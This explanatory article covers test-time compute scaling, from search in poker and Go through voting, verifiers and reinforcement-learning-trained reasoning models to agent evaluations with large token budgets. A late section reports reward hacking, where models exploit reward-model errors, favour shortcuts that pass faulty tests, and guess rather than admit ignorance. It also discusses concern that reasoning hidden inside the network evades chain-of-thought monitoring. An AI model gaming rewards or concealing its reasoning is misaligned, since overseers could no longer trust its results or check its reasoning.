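# Test-time compute scaling: reasoning models as a second way to scale AI

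## How extra computation at answer time improves answers

Test-time compute, or inference compute, is the computation used to run a trained AI model on a task, as opposed to the computation used to train it. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, units that are often only part of a word. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer runs the network over a vast body of text and adjusts the parameters so that it predicts each next token a little better. Researchers measure computation in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOPs for each token it writes, roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training takes about 6N per token, because the developer also has to work backwards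 through the network to find how each parameter should change. Pretraining on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOPs, compared with about 2ND for writing D tokens.

Until 2024, developers improved language models mainly by pretraining larger ones on more text. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, wrote out long reasoning before it answered, which drew attention to a second method, using more computation on each question without changing the model. The case for this method rests on two claims. The first is that performance rises predictably with test-time compute, so developers can estimate the gain before paying for it. The second is that test-time compute can substitute for model size, so a small model given more time can match a large one that answers at once. The first claim can hold without the second, because performance may rise predictably but too slowly to justify the expense.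 Both claims predate o1, and the clearest evidence for them comes from games.

### Search in poker, Go and Hex

Noam Brown, later one of the researchers behind o1, spent his doctorate building poker programs. In *Strategic Games*, a lecture for Stanford's CS25, he recalled that his programs sometimes trained for two months on thousands of processors and then played almost instantly from a lookup table, while their human opponents took up to five minutes over a hard decision. So he tried adding search, in which the program works out a better strategy for the current situation before it acts. He measured exploitability, the amount a strategy would lose to the worst possible opponent. Making the model about 100 times larger, which had taken him three or four years, halved exploitability, while adding search cut it by a factor of about seven. Extrapolating from the results without search, Brown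 estimated that a model would have to grow about 100,000 times to match that.

The figure is an extrapolation, because nobody built the 100,000-times-larger model. The match results are at least consistent with it. Noam Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), report that the 2015 program lost to four professionals by 9.1 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per hundred hands. The 2017 program, after a year of work on search, beat four professionals by about 15 big blinds per hundred hands.

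Go shows a similar gap. On the Elo scale, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero stood at around 5,200, well above the 3,600 or so that Brown counts as superhuman. Without search during play, it fell to about 3,000. Brown's rule of thumb is that gaining 120 Elo points requires doubling either model size and training or the amount of search. By that rule, making up 2,000 points without search would take nearly 17 doublings of model size and training, or about a 100,000-fold increase. Using the full 2,200-point gap gives more than 300,000, so these estimates are very rough. Brown was already applying this lesson to language models when Imbue (2023) interviewed him. He said researchers were scaling up training, "but the inference cost is still fixed."

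Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured what Brown had inferred by extending lines on a chart. He used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. His players were trained with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns entirely by playing itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a tree search through the moves that might follow. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying the size of the network and the length of training, and saved 2,800 snapshots. During training, every model searched a tree of 64 positions before each move. He then had snapshots play on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training compute, a player needed about 15 times less test-time compute to keep the same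 rating, until the tree reached the minimum of one position.

This exchange rate is between multiples of compute, not absolute numbers of FLOPs. Searching 15 times harder on one move takes very little compute compared with training ten times longer, but over enough moves the total search compute catches up. Jones had expected a given improvement to take much less compute at test time than in training, and was surprised that the two traded so readily. On reflection, he attributed this to a difference in scope, since search has to find a good move in one position while training has to improve play across all of them. For any given snapshot, strength follows an S-shaped curve as the search grows, so the gains predictably level off.

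Hex, Go and poker are well suited to extra computation because their rules fix which moves are legal and every game ends with an undisputed result. A program can play out the consequences of a move as often as it likes, and a network can learn to judge positions from millions of results. A question about contract law has no list of permitted next sentences and no final score. Jones warned that the smoothness of his curves might be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules, though *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar scaling with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. Search methods did not always carry over even between games. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Noam Brown pointed out that the tree search that worked in Go does not work in poker. He also said that extra time should help when finding a solution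 is much harder than recognising one. That is true of a Sudoku, but not of naming the capital of Bhutan, which someone who doesn't know it can't work out by thinking longer.

### Writing more, and trying more often

The easiest way to make a language model compute more is to have it write more. If the answer must come in the next token, the model gets one pass through the network to produce it. Chain-of-thought prompting, which dates from 2022, gives the model more passes. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model imitates them by writing intermediate steps (its chain of thought) before the final answer. For example, if asked how many cars are in a car park that had three before two more arrived, it first writes that there were three, that two more arrived and that 3 + 2 = 5. Each step takes another few dozen passes and becomes input for the next.

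A single chain can go wrong at any step, so the next idea was to write several. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per question, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and took the most common final answer. They reasoned that different correct chains lead to the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to lead to different answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, this raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% without further training. A 20-billion-parameter model improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%, so here test-time compute helped the more capable model most and could not make up for a weak one. The summary of a later interview with Noam Brown, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, goes further and says reasoning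 models could only have come after GPT-4. According to Brown's slides, voting raised the score of Google's Minerva on the harder MATH benchmark from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains levelled off before 100 samples.

Votes flatten even while the pool of samples keeps improving, and a little probability shows why. Suppose a model solves some problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

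pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 63% with a hundred attempts and more than 99% with five hundred.

The share of a benchmark's problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the problems, where p is the model's chance of solving a given problem in one attempt. Putting the average p into the formula instead gives too high a result. Suppose a model solves half the problems 20% of the time and the other half never. Its average p is 10%, for which the formula gives 65% after ten attempts. The true figure is 45%, and it can't exceed 50% however many attempts the model makes.

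*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, using up to 10,000 samples per problem. Coverage often rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of samples. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek went from 15.9% coverage with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Sampling a cheaper model several times could also cost less than using a more expensive one once. Five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for about 11 dollars in total, while one attempt per bug with GPT-4o fixed 24% for 39 dollars. The best model size for a fixed number of FLOPs depended on the task. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than the 70-billion version on three sets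 of maths problems, but the larger model nearly always had higher coverage on competitive programming.

Brown and colleagues fitted a simple formula to most of their curves, but they said it was less exact than the scaling laws for training, and it fit the results on formal proofs poorly. Li, Qian and Mou later used a small number of samples to estimate how good the best answer in a much larger set would be (*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, 2026). Their method predicts the score a reward model gives an answer, not whether the answer is right.

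High coverage is also useful only if the correct sample can be identified. A program can do this when the task is code with tests or a proof in a formal language, but there is usually no such program for ordinary maths problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the smaller Llama's coverage of MATH problems rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while its accuracy under the best of the usual selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. In the example where p is 1%, a hundred samples contain about one correct answer and 99 wrong ones, so a wrong answer that appears more than once or twice will win the vote. Further sampling makes that outcome more certain. Tests for code can also be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found inconsistent tests in 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, and for 35 of 122 programming problems the tests rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

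### Scoring the steps

A verifier is a program or model that judges whether an answer, or a step in it, is correct. Where no exact checker exists, researchers train one. An outcome reward model learns from complete solutions labelled by whether the final answer is right. A process reward model scores every step, and the best-known early one came from OpenAI. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had people mark the steps of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To get more useful labels, they mostly chose solutions that the current reward model rated highly despite a wrong final answer, because the reward model had missed at least one error in each. They then trained a version of GPT-4 to predict the label at the end of each step.

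The verifier scores a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%. If one of those steps falls to 10%, the score falls to about 6%, which is appropriate in mathematics, where one wrong step can invalidate a solution. Lightman and colleagues used this verifier to choose among up to 1,860 samples per problem and solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat both majority voting and an outcome reward model, and its lead grew with the number of samples. This partly addresses the plateau, but the method required a great deal of human labour.

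Later work mostly drops the human labellers. Instead, the model writes several continuations from each step of a solution, and the step's label is the share of them that reach the known correct answer. If six of eight do, the step gets 0.75. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) uses a typical setup, with 15 solutions per question and eight continuations from every step. The score estimates the chance of finishing correctly from that step, so a sound step on a difficult route can score badly.

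Scores for unfinished solutions make it possible to search through solutions as game-playing programs search through moves. In beam search with 16 beams and a width of four, the model writes 16 candidate first steps, the process reward model scores them, and the program keeps the best four. The model then writes four possible next steps from each of these, which makes 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. Abandoning bad starts early saves computation. But if the search cuts every beginning that leads to a correct solution, no amount of later computation can bring one back, as Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*.

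### How much it buys

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared these methods on equal budgets. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, and 500 MATH problems, which they sorted into five difficulty bins by how often the model got each one right in 2,048 attempts. Their baseline was best-of-N: write N full solutions and let the verifier choose. (They added up the scores of all solutions with the same answer, which makes it partly a vote.)

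Beam search clearly beat best-of-N when the budget was small, but its lead disappeared, and often reversed, as the budget grew towards 256 samples. This happened because the effect of beam search depended on question difficulty. On the two easiest bins, more beam search made the results worse, because a strong search finds solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. A more elaborate search that looked several steps ahead before scoring did worst for the compute it used. Beam search kept its advantage on the third and fourth bins, and no method made much difference on the hardest.

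Snell and colleagues also tried revisions, in which the model writes an answer, reads it and writes another. Prompting alone did not get the models of the time to correct themselves (reinforcement learning has since changed that), so the researchers fine-tuned one on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. Its answers improved with each round, but it also changed about 38% of its correct answers back to wrong ones, so the researchers used a vote or the verifier to choose from the whole sequence. Spending the entire budget on one line of revisions (serial scaling) worked best for easy questions, while hard questions also needed some separate fresh starts (parallel scaling).

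Choosing the best method for each difficulty bin cut the compute needed by up to about a factor of four. With revisions, 64 samples beat 256 from plain best-of-N, and with search, 16 did about as well as 64. The fourfold figure excludes the compute used to estimate difficulty, which was 2,048 samples per question in this experiment. To achieve this potential saving, a working system would have to estimate difficulty with far less compute.

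The substitution claim got its most direct test when Snell and colleagues set the small model against one about 14 times larger that answered once, with equal total FLOPs on both sides. Call the size ratio M, and let R be the number of tokens the model will write over its working life divided by the number of tokens in its pretraining. The larger model costs M times as much to train and M times as much per token written. If the small model may spend the whole difference on inference, it can use

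M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its usual inference compute. The first term matches the larger model's running costs. The second is the saving on training, spread over all the tokens the model will ever write; the 3 is the ratio of 6ND to 2ND. For M = 14:

| R (tokens written ÷ pretraining tokens) | From cheaper running | From cheaper training | Total allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 390 | 404 times |
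| 1 | 14 | 39 | 53 times |
| 10 | 14 | 3.9 | about 18 times |

Heavy use therefore favours the larger model. Training happens only once, so the more questions the small model answers, the less of the compute saved by training a smaller model is left for each. As use grows, the small model's allowance falls towards 14 tries for each single try by the larger model. Snell and colleagues compared the two at R = 0.16, 0.79 and 22, where a higher R means heavier use. These values allowed the small model roughly 258, 63 and 16 tries per question. The small model generally won on easy and medium questions, or when R was low, while the larger model tended to win on hard questions or with heavy use. If anything, the comparison favoured the small model, because the larger model got no extra test-time compute and had more parameters but no more training text.

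A developer can also spend the same training budget on a smaller model trained on far more text. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculated the best combination of parameters, training tokens and samples for a developer who knows in advance how much sampling there will be. The usual rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter accounts only for training compute. When the researchers included repeated sampling, the optimum shifted to much smaller models with much more training, and these outperformed the larger ones on all eight tasks. On one task, predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters scored 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for one with 455 million. At the experiment's budgets, the smaller model had about 3,100 training tokens per parameter and 27 samples per question, compared with 21 and two for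 the larger model.

This conflicts less with the previous result than it seems to, because the larger model there had 14 times the training budget, while both models here had the same budget. It is unclear how far the finding carries over to frontier systems. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks were simple, and the score was pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any sample is right. A developer who chooses a smaller model based on that score is assuming they will have a verifier that can identify the right sample.

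## How reinforcement learning trains models to reason at length

Voting, verifiers and beam search add computation around a model without training the model to use it. For o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model itself to spend more computation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a reward scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A reasoning model is a language model trained in this way to write long chains of thought.

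OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented its main evidence in two scatter plots of o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. Accuracy rose smoothly with training compute in one plot and with test-time compute in the other. Both plots showed compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the amount, so equal gains in accuracy required ever larger increases in compute.

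GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, had solved 12% of the 2024 problems. o1 solved 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. Parallel sampling therefore still helped a model that already reasoned at length, but raising the score from 74% to 93% required 1,000 times as many samples. Voting helped much less on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where using 64 samples raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

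OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the data or the numbers on the compute axes of its plots. Readers could see that accuracy rose, but not how much compute each further point required, so the plots only loosely support the claim of predictable gains. OpenAI also showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chains for signs of misbehaviour.

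### Rewarding answers that check out

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues had already published a simple version of the training loop in *STaR* (2022). They gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write out reasoning for every question in a training set. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned (further trained) the original model on it, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and added this reasoning to the training data without the hint. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger.

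Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that keeping right answers and discarding wrong ones approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0. This method can also train the model on bad reasoning. When a question has five options, nonsensical reasoning has about a one-in-five chance of leading to the right answer and entering the training data.

Four months after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a training method that worked at full scale in the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), later published in *Nature*. Its first model, R1-Zero, started from a pretrained model and used no human examples of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, with separate marked sections for the reasoning and the final answer. A program compared mathematical answers with the known results or ran code against tests. It gave one reward for correctness and another for following the format,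 and neither depended on the content of the reasoning.

The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts these rewards into an advantage for each answer:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where r_i is the reward for answer i, G is the number of answers in the group, and std is the standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and, leaving format aside, correct answers earn 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely, with limits on how far the model can move. If only one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Cai,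 Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, stress that the hardest problems therefore teach the model nothing.

All the tokens in an answer share its advantage. A chain of reasoning that makes and corrects a mistake gets the same reward as one that goes straight to the answer, and length is not penalized. This probably helps explain how R1-Zero changed over 10,400 training steps. Its one-sample accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and voting raised it to 86.7%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, with more checking and more attempts at alternative methods. This doesn't show that the added length caused the higher accuracy, but both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, which suggests that the old limit had been holding the model back.

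R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. That reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

### Learning to reason, or just writing more

Once reasoning models existed, other developers could train models on their reasoning instead of using reinforcement learning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) picked 1,000 hard and varied questions from a pool of 59,000 and collected reasoning for them from one of Google's Gemini models. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. A grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, so the model seems to have learned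 to work at length more than it learned any particular mathematics.

Training one model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples for this, and its distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the same exam. The low cost of training distilled models does not include the cost of training the stronger model.

Muennighoff and colleagues also controlled how long their model reasoned, a technique they named budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they inserted the marker that ends it. To lengthen it, they blocked that marker and appended the word "Wait". Budget forcing raised the score from 50.0% to 56.7%, and the gains flattened out by the sixth "Wait". The test had 30 problems, so fine-tuning added seven correct answers and budget forcing added two.

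*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of s1's upward curve came from cutting answers short. A model forced to answer too early does badly, and its score recovers as the length limit loosens, which looks like test-time scaling. Models with no training on long reasoning produced the same curve. Appending "Wait" usually led to the same answer, and sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. One distilled R1 model averaged 77.8% whether "Wait" was appended zero, one or two times. But for R1-Zero, reinforcement learning raised the best score the model could reach. A curve of accuracy rising with length is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason, since interrupting almost any model will produce one.

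### Effort settings and unreadable reasoning

Developers now let users set how long a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, has three sizes with roughly five or six effort settings each (Raschka, 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*). Changing the setting changes how much the model writes before answering, but not its parameters. Models learn to follow the setting during training. For example, a developer can state the effort level in the prompt and penalize long answers more when the level is low. One GPT-5.6 setting, Ultra, also divides the work among four subagents. Raschka expects this to save time more than raise scores. A benchmark result for GPT-5.6 means little without the model size and effort setting. The range of time spent on tasks has also widened. Noam Brown's slides put o1 at seconds, o3 at minutes, and current systems built around models at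 days or weeks.

Counting tokens measures a model's reasoning effort only if the model reasons in tokens. In early September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved the performance of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model but would reveal less of its "thinking". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the technique is "recurrent depth". A model with this design runs some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token, and the intermediate results stay inside the network as numbers.

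*What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that he had also co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. These press reports and outside researchers' judgements make it plausible that some of Astra's reasoning now happens outside the text, but they do not establish how much. If the design spreads, token counts will understate test-time compute, because a network that runs all its layers four times per token uses about four times the usual 2N FLOPs.

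### Does the training add ability?

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve new problems, or it might only make the model more reliable on problems that the base model, before this training, could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing the pass@k of models before and after training. The trained models scored higher when k, the number of samples, was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made solutions the base model could already produce more likely, but narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Distillation did widen that range, because the teacher model supplied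 new methods.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model with 7 billion parameters, which raised its one-sample accuracy on 500 MATH problems from 64.5% to 77.5%. The base model reached 76.2% with two samples per problem if a perfect judge picked the better one. The gain from training therefore looks small when measured in samples, but the trained model needs no judge. Training also lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples, from 96.2% to 93.0%.

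Their explanation for the fall is that training continues on problems the model can already solve. Training uses eight samples per problem. If one of them is correct, the estimated chance of success per sample is 1/8, so the chance that at least one of 256 samples is correct is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is practically 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still makes the most likely solutions more likely, and the model stops producing rarer ones.

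Some researchers reply that pass@k overstates the base model's ability because it counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted a correct answer only if another model judged the reasoning sound. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters beat its base at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection by reading the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it solved. They found sound reasoning for 24. Base models also overtook trained ones on programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Guessing therefore probably affects the AIME results, but it can't explain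 the whole pattern.

Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Cai and colleagues cite work on prolonged training (ProRL) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled runs can extend what a model solves. Longer ordinary training does not seem to be enough. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

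The choice of problems seems to matter more. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO gives no training signal when every sample fails, but their method gives each failure a negative reward, which pushes the model away from its wrong answers. The version they recommend, which weights problems by how much each could still add, showed smaller gains. Its pass@256 roughly matched the base model's on three of four benchmarks, and its ten-point gain on the 2025 AIME amounts to three problems.

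In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues instead showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near or beyond its limit, then resumed reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose 9.8 points above that of the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Some of the new ability presumably came from the teacher, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

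The cleanest test so far avoids both teachers and unknown pretraining data. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only on problems harder than those in pretraining, and only when its training problems took 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had mastered.

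In experiments on three small models, Qu (2026) also found, in *Primitives and Paths*, that a model that performed every step reliably could still fail to learn how to combine the steps if it never sampled a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

Studies of what changes inside the network tend to support the sceptics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traced most of the change to late-layer features that govern formatting, and adjusting those features recovered around 80% of the gain. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a one-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training and found that its internal signals of arithmetic mistakes barely changed. Yet its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, so the narrowing that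 Yue and colleagues saw is not inevitable, although the rise amounts to only three of 128 problems.

This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at what it could already do occasionally, and that it adds ability when the training problems are slightly too hard for the model to solve beforehand. Both effects are useful to someone who can make only one attempt per question. Since all these models have 32 billion parameters or fewer, it is much less certain that the balance between the two effects is the same for frontier systems.

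In 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems. No one had written the proofs down before, so the systems cannot have copied them whole from their pretraining text. But a base model might still write such a proof once in a billion attempts, so the proof alone is not enough to tell whether reinforcement learning created the ability or made an existing one usable. Testing this would require giving the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts, which only the developer can do for a proprietary system.

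### Side effects of rewarding checkable answers

Reinforcement learning strengthens any behaviour that earns a reward, including reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task. OpenAI reported instances of reward hacking in its safety tests of o1. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because a model trained at large scale tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes. It used them to judge general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because longer use risked reward hacking.

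Automatic checkers are harder to fool, but they also make mistakes, as the faulty tests in programming benchmarks show. In the analysis by Wen and colleagues, the average advantage of sound reasoning is proportional to (1 − p)(α − β), where p is the share of a model's attempts that use sound reasoning, α is the chance that sound reasoning earns the reward, and β is the chance that unsound reasoning does. They assume that α is larger than β, in which case training favours sound reasoning. If a shortcut passes the tests more often than sound reasoning does, β is larger than α and training strengthens the shortcut instead. Zhang and colleagues reduced reward hacking by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers, but they used artificial problems in which a program could check every step.

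A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else also gives no credit for admitting ignorance. "I don't know" earns 0, while a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. OpenAI's o3 hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as fact, more often than o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. That is consistent with the incentive, but the models differ in too many ways to conclude that the reward was the cause.

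## How far longer reasoning improves results, and where it fails

In December 2024, three months after o1 appeared, OpenAI let the ARC Prize Foundation test an early version of its next reasoning model, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of small visual puzzles that most people find easy. GPT-4o had scored 5%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), o3 scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle and 87.5% at $4,560 per puzzle, with the second run using about 172 times as much compute. A person would solve a puzzle for about $5. ARC Prize has revised its estimates of o3's costs twice and now bases them on the price of a related model, o3-pro.

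The extra compute went into more samples per puzzle, not longer reasoning. On the 100 puzzles, the cheaper run used 33.5 million tokens for six samples per puzzle, and the expensive one used 5.7 billion for 1,024. Each sample took about 56,000 tokens in both runs. The gain of 11.8 points therefore came from parallel scaling, like o1's gains from voting and re-ranking.

The two results look like steady progress when cost is plotted on a logarithmic axis, but this hides how quickly the cost rises. The score increases by about 5.3 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If that slope held, each further point would raise the cost of a puzzle by about 55%, and a score of 98.5% would cost about $550,000 per puzzle. The calculation only illustrates the problem, because two results can't establish a slope and no curve stays straight as it approaches 100%.

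In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic x-axis means that constant gains require exponentially rising costs. The curves for plain repeated sampling in *Large Language Monkeys* are just as straight between about 20% and 80%, so OpenAI's plots could not show that o1 did better than repeated sampling. OpenAI also had not published results for o1 and o3 at the same cost. Ord wanted to see steeper curves or higher plateaus. He was less impressed by a curve that only shifts left, which lowers the cost of every score by the same factor.

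Ord guessed that AI would beat o3's top score at the same cost as a human in less than six years. It took well under two years, and prices kept falling. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reports that a model from July 2026 scored 89.0% at $0.02 per puzzle, about 230,000 times less than o3's estimated cost. Part of that fall may come from lower profit margins and from developers training on similar puzzles, as OpenAI had already done with o3. By November 2026 the leading models scored 98.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Ord was right about the shape of the curve for a given model, but that shape is little help in predicting how long a score will stay expensive.

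### What larger budgets buy

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how agents perform with larger token budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). An agent is a model that works through many steps, usually with tools such as a command line. The researchers tested three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and replaced earlier steps with a summary when the text grew too long for the model to read at once. The table shows the average gain over results at the budgets that published evaluations typically allow. Where those budgets vary, the gain is measured from the top of the range.

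| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
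| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of the same research, reports much larger gains on software. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and by about 22% on maths and academic questions, although the limit for Humanity's Last Exam was 5 million. The software figures differ because they start from different budgets. Some published software evaluations already allow 7 or 16 million tokens, and most of the improvement comes below those budgets.

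On HealthBench, where models give medical advice and can't check it by running code, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

The method also makes extra compute look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and the researchers counted a task as solved from the first correct one onwards. A curve built this way can never fall, so it can't show a model abandoning a right answer for a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues instead scored the first or last answer from runs without feedback, results dropped on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. In half the runs, models also learned whether each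 answer was correct, which few users could tell them. This feedback raised the gain on Humanity's Last Exam from 8.3 points to 15.5.

The effect on hacking tasks was larger. AISI estimates each model's 80% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

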